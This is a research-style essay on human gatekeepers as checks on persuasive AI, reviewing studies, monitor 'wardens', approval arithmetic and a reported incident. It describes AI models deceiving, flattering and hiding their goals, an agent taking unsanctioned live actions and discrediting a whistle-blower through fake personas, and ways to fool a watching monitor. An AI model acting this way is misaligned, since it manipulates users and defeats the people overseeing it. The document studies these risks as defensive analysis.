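People who felt surer of an answer were harder to persuade in every experiment, but mainly when they were right. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the AI's record could not have affected the comparison. Among people whose answer was correct, the AI's estimated success rate fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people whose answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are right may know enough to find the flaw in a false argument, but there is no such flaw to find when they are wrong.

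This gave truth an advantage over falsehood, but only among people who were already confident. The advantage disappeared when people saw a hint instead of having a conversation, so being able to question the adviser may help. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

Personality mattered less. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition, which means enjoyment of effortful thinking, were about 4 percentage points harder to persuade. After a correction for testing ten traits, that result narrowly missed statistical significance, though the matching result for changes in confidence reached it. Even if the effect is real, the gap between a student well above average and one well below it would be about 8 points, compared with the 27-point drop that feedback produced in the never-right assistant's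 success.

The AI also succeeded more often when it flattered the person in its opening message, even after the researchers allowed for what the person had just written. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the flattery, so people who were about to agree may have been easier to compliment. In the experiment with a button for flagging manipulation, people didn't report most of the flattery.

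### Error or intention

At the end of Experiment 1, students rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. For the never-right assistant, the average ratings were 5.7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for being told to mislead. This assistant had instructions to argue for the wrong answers and could have answered correctly without them.

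Both ratings rose as the assistant's record got worse, so students could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the assistant was mistaken or dishonest. They may not have had enough information to tell, since the assistant could write the same sentence in either case.

Whether an adviser is mistaken or deceitful affects what a person should do next. If its mistakes are honest, checking a sample of its work gives a fair idea of the rest. But a deceitful adviser may answer accurately whenever it expects to be checked and lie only when the answer matters. Someone who mistakes deceit for error could keep trusting the adviser on questions where it has always done well.

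### Labels

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner during it identified the chatbot as AI.

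The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. Similarly, in Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, 94% of people who had talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI without being told.

Labeling a message as AI-generated does little to reduce its persuasive effect, even when people might not have guessed the source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages changed views of policies by 9.74 points on average. Persuasion did not differ reliably between messages labeled as written by an AI and those labeled as written by a human, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people who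 held conspiracy beliefs or other poorly supported beliefs. A chatbot reduced those beliefs about equally well whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert. The advice to lie about a die roll was also just as effective when people knew that an AI had written it.

Some older studies found that people think less of text when they are told an AI wrote it. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), cites an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but were no less likely to say they intended to use the advice. Studies may therefore disagree partly because some measure people's opinion of a source and others measure whether people follow it.

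### Warnings and statements of purpose

A third group in the chatbot experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and its method, and included an order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. People in this group argued back more in their minds and thought the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave it sooner.

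People saw all of this information together, so nobody knows which part helped. Learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose may have mattered more than learning the purpose. The effect might also fade once people have seen many such notices.

A statement of purpose has a more basic limit as a safety measure, because it can reveal only what an honest operator has told the AI to do. If an AI had acquired a goal that nobody gave it, its instructions would look harmless.

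Vaguer warnings have had mixed results. A short general warning reduced political persuasion in one experiment mentioned earlier. Jones and colleagues told all their students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but the AI still succeeded with 79% of students in Experiment 1. Because every student received the warning, we can't tell whether it helped.

The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment lowered the share of people choosing a promoted book by 5.7 percentage points. Based on the standard errors Salvi and colleagues report, the true change could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. A fall of 12 points would have removed about a third of the chatbot's influence, so the study does not show that such labels are useless.

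People may also read a label without taking it in. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of their chosen book, then repeated the offer after explaining which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by almost the same amount, about 5 percentage points, whether or not people had seen the labels.

### Teaching people how the models work

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which users play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, then pick which of two acceptable replies would earn more reward. The tutorial also shows how models can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

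The 274 American participants either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. A GPT-4o assistant then asked them to give to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The odds that a person would agree were 42% lower after the tutorial. If 50 in every 100 people agreed after the video, about 37 would agree after the tutorial, though the data are consistent with anything from 26 to 49.

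Participants knew the payments were imaginary, and nobody tested whether the effect lasts. The reason the tutorial worked is also unclear. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who gave in. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The examples of manipulation may have put people on guard. If so, the tutorial worked as an unusually long warning, and its lessons about training models added little.

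People who rated themselves as more expert in AI were not reliably harder to persuade, and neither were people with more education.

The tutorial seems to have made people resist legitimate requests as well. Fewer people agreed in each of the three situations, including the appeal for Save the Children. Fan and colleagues found some signs of better judgement among those who agreed to pay. On average, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than people who had watched the video ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the assistant with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused. If the tutorial led some would-be small donors to refuse, the average gift to the charity would rise even if nobody gave more.

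### A second AI that watches

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people a different kind of AI adviser, a "warden" that reads the user's conversation with an assistant. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden either sends the user a private comment or stays silent. It can't block anything or see the assistant's internal reasoning.

Each of 120 participants worked through four tasks with an assistant: choosing between job candidates, picking a business strategy, investing in a fund and deciding how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the weaker candidate or a fund that paid the broker a high fee. These hostile assistants succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

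The coding task comes closest to a gatekeeper's decision. The hostile agent tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder, and the warden lowered its success rate by 39 percentage points. The reduction was similar in the strategy and investment tasks. In the job candidate task it was only 19 points, which could have been chance.

The warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the hostile assistant's Gemini 3 Flash, so it did not need to be as capable as the AI it was watching. A weak warden also helped in a much larger set of simulations in which language models played the users as well. Hostile assistants succeeded in 34.7% of these conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. These results are weak evidence about people, because Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well.

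In the simulations, telling the user to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens. The trial with real people had no group that received only such a warning, so the warden's specific comments may have mattered less than the reminder that something could be wrong.

A warden may also do worse against an opponent that knows about it. The assistants in the trial had a hidden goal and instructions to stay in character. A more determined assistant could write messages meant to reassure the warden, or tell the user that the warden always overreacts. When someone warned the open-source maintainer about malicious code in July 2026, the agent behind the code tried to discredit the person who gave the warning.

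### The price of suspicion

The warden also made people less likely to accept sound advice. When it was present, honest assistants led people to the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, it wrongly classified a fair discussion of the candidates as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it sometimes treated advice to seek the best average return as manipulation.

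Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common hostile assistants are. If a share *p* of conversations are hostile, a warden prevents 35 × *p* bad decisions per hundred conversations and spoils 8.6 × (1 − *p*) good ones. The good outweighs the harm only if the average benefit of preventing a bad decision, divided by the average harm of spoiling a good one, exceeds the factor below.

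| Hostile share of conversations | How much worse a hostile success must be than a rejected piece of good advice |
|---|---|
| 20% | About the same |
| 10% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 24 times |
| 0.1% | 245 times |

A shopper whose assistant is nearly always honest would probably be better off without this warden. But it might be well worth having for someone guarding access to a dangerous system, because a wrong approval there could easily be hundreds of times worse than a needless refusal.

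The estimate of 8.6 points is rough because it rests on about 120 honest conversations with a warden and 120 without. The true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large. Some of the difference may also be harmless. Users who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder often offered to upload the particular files it needed, which is arguably a better way to work.

Few of the other studies measured whether a protection also made people reject good advice. The policy questions in the chatbot experiment had no right answer, so halving the chatbot's influence may have protected people or kept them from learning something useful. To judge a protection, researchers need to test it with both good and bad advice, as Wachowiak and colleagues did.

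### Showing people that they can be fooled

*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) tested training that seems to have made people more discerning, not just more suspicious. Students learned to tell advertisements that cite a real expert from those that use a false one, such as an actor posing as an authority. Afterwards, they found the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive.

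The training worked best when students first saw that they were vulnerable. They rated a misleading advertisement, and the researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had been fooled. Just telling students that they could be fooled helped less. This fits the Ohio State study, in which learning how many people had obeyed in Milgram's experiments changed what participants predicted about others but not about themselves.

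These results suggest that accurate self-prediction helps people resist. Someone who believes she can't be fooled has no reason to use the defences she has learned, so overconfidence could make her less likely to resist. But Sagarin and colleagues measured how persuasive students found advertisements. They did not compare students' estimates of their chances of resisting with what the students later did.

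Nobody seems to have repeated this training with an AI persuader. The closest is the feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which showed some students that the assistant had just talked them into a wrong answer. But those students then faced the same assistant again, so they may have learned to distrust it without learning anything about themselves. In a better test, one AI would mislead people about something harmless. After being shown what had happened, they would talk to a different AI that gives some of them good advice and others bad.

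Such training could also backfire. In every experiment by Jones and colleagues, people were easier to persuade when they felt less sure of their answer. If being fooled taught people to doubt their own judgement in general, they might rely on the next AI even more. The training would have to lower their confidence that they can resist persuasion without lowering their confidence in what they know.

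## Relying on a person as gatekeeper

Outside the AI-box game, a gatekeeper is anyone whose consent an AI needs before it gains access or takes an action. Examples include an operator who approves an agent's use of company files and a maintainer who decides which changes enter a shared program. Training and warnings may make gatekeepers harder to persuade, but whether an organisation can rely on one as its last check also depends on what the job requires, how often the AI can ask, and who else has a say.

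### The case for a person

The argument in favour of a human gatekeeper has three premises:

1. A person can refuse without winning the debate.
2. A person can stop reading.
3. An employer can bind the person by a rule that no argument suspends.
4. So an AI can argue far better than its gatekeeper and still not get what it wants.

Yudkowsky accepted the first premise when he wrote the rules of the AI-box game, which let the gatekeeper resist by "simple refusal to be convinced". Such a refusal can be reasonable. Someone who knows that the other side argues better than they do should expect to hear good arguments for false conclusions, so failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that there is none. But being able to refuse doesn't make refusing easy. The students who handed over their unlocked phones were free to say no, and nearly all complied.

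The second premise is truer of real jobs than of the game. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes a sceptic who thought he could win by typing "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. But the game requires the gatekeeper to keep talking. An employer can let gatekeepers end a conversation or limit how much the AI may write. Limiting length might help a little, since it removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, though the AI was still as persuasive as they were.

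The third premise is a rule, which lets people outside the conversation decide beforehand. If nobody may widen an AI's access without a second signature, the gatekeeper only has to check for the signature. The readiness to follow a procedure that led Milgram's participants to keep pressing switches would here make the gatekeeper more likely to refuse. But employees also break rules, sometimes for reasons they have thought through, like the operator in the first section who granted access while the second signatory was away.

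### The case against

The opposing argument doesn't need to deny any of this:

1. A gatekeeper who has to judge requests must take in what the AI writes.
2. The AI can make many attempts, and one approval may be enough.
3. An employer may choose a gatekeeper for a confidence that does not predict resistance.
4. So a person who nearly always refuses can still be a weak last check.

The first premise holds for any gatekeeper who is allowed to approve a request based on the AI's case. The organisation employs a person because some requests deserve approval. If it wanted every request refused, it would not need anyone to read them. An AI might be able to convincingly imitate the evidence that would properly earn the gatekeeper's approval, especially on a technical subject where most of what he knows about the request comes from the AI.

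Much of the disagreement therefore stems from how much discretion the job involves. The case for a gatekeeper is strong when the job is to check for a signature, because the person can ignore the AI's opinions. Someone deciding whether an AI has become trustworthy has to consider those opinions, and would not be doing the job if they walked away or refused on principle.

The third premise is stronger than the evidence supports. The studies of social pressure did not record forecasts and behaviour from the same people, so people who are confident they would resist might still hold out better than people who doubt it, though an employer has no good evidence that they do.

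### Many attempts on one person

The example below shows why repeated attempts matter. Its numbers are invented, because nobody knows how often a trained gatekeeper would yield to a capable AI.

Suppose a gatekeeper yields to 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Her chance of refusing 100 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so her chance of yielding at least once is about 63%. Over ten attempts, that chance is just under 10%. To keep it to 1% over 100 attempts, she could yield to no more than about one attempt in 10,000.

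This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Without that assumption, if each attempt has an average 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It would be 1% if the attempts always succeeded or failed together, and 100% if exactly one of the hundred succeeded every time.

If people differ in how easily they yield, a gatekeeper chosen at random is less likely to yield at least once over many attempts than if everyone yielded at the same average rate. Suppose nine people in ten never yield and the tenth yields to 10% of attempts, so the average is still 1%. Over 100 attempts the tenth person will almost certainly yield, so the chance that a randomly chosen gatekeeper yields is about 10%, compared with 63% if everyone yielded to 1% of attempts. But if an organisation picks ten gatekeepers at random and any of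 them can give approval alone, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one is the kind who yields.

A gatekeeper's memory could raise or lower the total. Quiz takers became harder for Claude to persuade as the questions went on, and a gatekeeper may trust an AI less after catching it in a lie. But people also get tired, and an AI that remembers earlier refusals may argue better the next time. A gatekeeper could grow warier for a week and then more careless over a year of harmless requests.

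Researchers have studied repeated attempts at phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent email to get the reader to click a harmful link. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran ten simulated campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. According to ATD's *Cybersecurity Training Proves Ineffective* (2026), 10% of the employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

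A constant 10% chance each month would give a 57% chance over eight months if the months were independent. The close match is partly luck, because the click rate varied between messages. HR Dive, a trade news site, reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on one message and 30.8% on another.

Some employees were evidently more likely to click than others, whether because they were less careful or because they read more of their email. More than a quarter failed at least twice and nearly 10% failed three times or more, according to SC Media UK's *Research*, and one person fell for every message. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, and 56% had still clicked at least once, only about 18% of employees would have clicked twice or more, and about 4% three times or more.

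People wrote those emails, which could not reply to the recipient. Clicking a link also takes a second in the middle of other work, whereas a gatekeeper can wait until the next day to approve a request. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would yield to an AI. They do show that even if few people fail on any one occasion, most of the staff can fail at least once within months, even when failures cluster.

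### Two people instead of one

An organisation can require two people to approve each request. In another invented example, each person yields to 5% of attempts. If their failures are independent, both yield to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attempts, one-twentieth of the rate for one person.

If each person yields with probability *p* and the two people's failures have a correlation of *r*, both yield with probability *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.02375, or about 2.6%. Once the first person has yielded, the second yields more than half the time. Adding the second person therefore cuts the risk by about half, whereas it would cut the risk to a twentieth if their failures were independent.

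| Invented arrangement | Chance of approval in one attempt | Chance in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One person who yields 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
| One person who yields 5% of the time | 5% | 99% |
| Two who each yield 5%, independently | 0.25% | 22% |
| Two who each yield 5%, correlation 0.5 | 2.6% | 93% |

Two approvers may fail together because they read the same messages, share the same training and trust the same employer. An argument that convinces one will often convince the other. If the second person knows that the first has approved, refusing also means contradicting a colleague. These factors push the risk above 0.25%. In principle, the risk could fall below 0.25% if the organisation paired people who tend to fall for different things, but it would first have to find out what those are.

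A second approver can also change how carefully the first one works. Suppose each relaxes because the other is there and now yields 15% of the time, still with a correlation of 0.5. They then yield together 8.6% of the time, which makes the pair a worse check than one careful person who yields 5% of the time.

Extra approvers also block more good requests. If two approvers each wrongly refuse 10% of sound requests and both must approve, the pair blocks 19% of sound requests when their mistakes are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. An organisation that makes its approvers more independent should therefore expect better safety but more needless refusals.

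### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) whose job included checking an AI. They used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted GPT-4's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained.

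Many consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, or pointed out problems. Its replies usually defended the original answer, more intensely the harder the consultants pushed. The first replies added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, later replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be more transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to GPT-4's credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant.

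*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The figure of 72 may cover only those who challenged GPT-4, since Walsh describes them as consultants who tried to validate its answers.

The study shows why questioning an AI is a poor way to check it. A consultant who asks "are you sure?" gets another answer from the same source, which can repeat the mistake with more figures attached. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output*, the volume of unrequested data and analysis could lead people to override their own expert judgement.

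The study provides evidence of the pressure on consultants, but Walsh does not report how many of them gave up a correct judgement. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", referring to systems in which a person reviews an AI's work before anyone uses it. Her claim goes well beyond the study's evidence, which is a record of what GPT-4 wrote to people doing one task.

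Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is an old model and that the business case may have no correct answer. He also points out that a student might defend a recommendation against a professor, and that an LLM asked to validate its answer responds much as people do. If the case has no correct answer, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to keep defending its answer, and a consultant who was persuaded by it was not necessarily misled.

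His objection doesn't resolve the main difficulty, though. If an AI defends right and wrong answers alike, the person checking it can't tell them apart by asking. An AI that backs down whenever anyone objects would be no better. Jones and colleagues found that models also differ in this, with GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoning a false answer and GPT-5 never doing so.

### The maintainer who refused

The agent that pressed an open-source maintainer in July 2026 was a much more determined persuader. AISI reported in August that it had run its cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including the attempt on the maintainer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These figures measure how often AIs misbehaved, not how often people resisted.

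Sinan Can Demir, the person who warned the maintainer, was a computer science student in Texas who had found the project while looking for ways to improve his résumé. The agent used its two accounts to answer his public warning with detailed arguments that he was wrong. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters report.

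He settled the question without their help. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, which confirmed his first conclusion. The maintainer then closed the proposal for security reasons. The isolation was important because, by AISI's account, the agent briefly had access to the test environment.

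Both people showed the abilities that the case for a human gatekeeper relies on. Neither had to win the argument, and neither accepted a friendly second opinion in place of looking at the code. But Demir's doubts also show how conversation can weaken a true, well-founded belief. He thought he was dealing with a human hacker. Knowing it was an AI might have made him warier, or led him to trust it when he shouldn't have.

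AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but describes the margin in several cases as "narrow, resting on human vigilance". AISI also cautions that a mistake in the instructions had led the agent in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed, and that it cannot yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### What one refusal can show

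A single refusal refutes the claim that a capable AI can talk anybody into anything, at least for the models involved here and over about a day and a half.

Even if maintainers approved 90% of such requests, they would still refuse one in ten, and this refusal could have been one of those. If trials are independent, it takes 59 refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that people yield less than 5% of the time, and 299 to show that they yield less than 1% of the time.

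The case also doesn't show what the maintainer would have done alone. The maintainer decided after a student they didn't know had examined the code and raised the alarm publicly, and most projects can't count on such help. The two judgements were linked, which helped in this case because the alert student protected the maintainer.

Publicized cases may make people seem better at catching deception than they are, because those who approve a harmful change may never find out and so can't report it. AISI reduced this problem by reviewing all 122 runs, including those in which nobody had complained, and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. Other cases in the news have usually not had such a review.

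The most important limit may be that Demir, the maintainer, could test whether the code contained malware. An operator deciding whether an AI would use wider access responsibly has no comparable test and must rely more on argument and past conduct. Demir's success is therefore better evidence about gatekeepers who can check a claim than about those who have to judge character.

### Making the check stronger

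Several changes to a gatekeeper's job follow from these arguments, but researchers have tested few of them against an AI trying to get approval.

Deciding the criteria beforehand would reduce how much the gatekeeper has to judge under pressure. A useful criterion is a fact that someone can look up, such as whether a named colleague has signed or an agreed test has passed. An instruction like "Release it only if you are convinced that it is safe" makes the decision depend entirely on the conversation with the AI. The organisation also needs a way to handle exceptions, because an AI with a good case will argue for one. It could send every exception to someone who has not talked to the AI. This approach seems sensible but is untested. An experiment could give half the participants a written criterion and tell the other half only to use their judgement, then compare how often each group approved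 bad requests and refused good ones.

Checking facts outside the conversation has better support. Walsh reports it as one of the recommendations drawn from the BCG study, but the study did not test it. The maintainer's case is a single example of it working. The closest randomised evidence comes from two experiments, one in which Wachowiak and colleagues tested a warden and one in which Jones and colleagues gave students feedback, but neither asked people to verify anything themselves.

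Even a thorough fact-check can't help when every statement is true but the proposed action is still a mistake, as with the operator and the missing signature. A fact-check can also fail if the outside source shares the errors of the AI being checked. Demir consulted a chatbot made by the same company as the model that was deceiving him. The chatbot answered correctly, but running the code gave him evidence that did not depend on any model's opinion.

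Requiring several approvers is a standard precaution in other fields, but there seems to be no experiment comparing how well one approver and two resist an AI persuader. The arithmetic suggests that the second approver's independence matters more than their title. Each could work from different evidence and record a judgement before learning the other's, so that neither just approves a colleague's decision. They should share warnings as soon as they find something wrong, since Demir's warning helped only because the maintainer saw it. An experiment would need to measure each approver's care as well as their joint decisions, to find out whether people check less carefully when someone else is also checking.

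The remaining change is to test how gatekeepers behave instead of relying on what they say about themselves. Phishing simulations show that an organisation can do this with thousands of people. The results would probably be informative, because failures cluster in the same people. At least 45% of the employees who clicked once clicked again, compared with about 33% if everyone had been equally likely to click. Nobody has yet shown that a test of this kind predicts resistance to a conversational AI. Failure rates also ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the message, which suggests that someone who passes one kind of test may fail another.

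UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports no significant relationship between whether employees had recently completed the annual training and whether they fell for phishing messages. According to HR Dive, the researchers advised putting more effort into technical measures that do not depend on an employee noticing the deception.

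A behavioural test is also much better at finding unreliable gatekeepers than at proving that one is reliable enough. To keep the risk over 100 attempts at 1%, the gatekeeper in the first example could yield to no more than about one attempt in 10,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 consecutive refusals, which is too many to test on one person. An organisation that needs a risk this low would have to limit how often the AI can ask or make sure that no single approval allows much damage.
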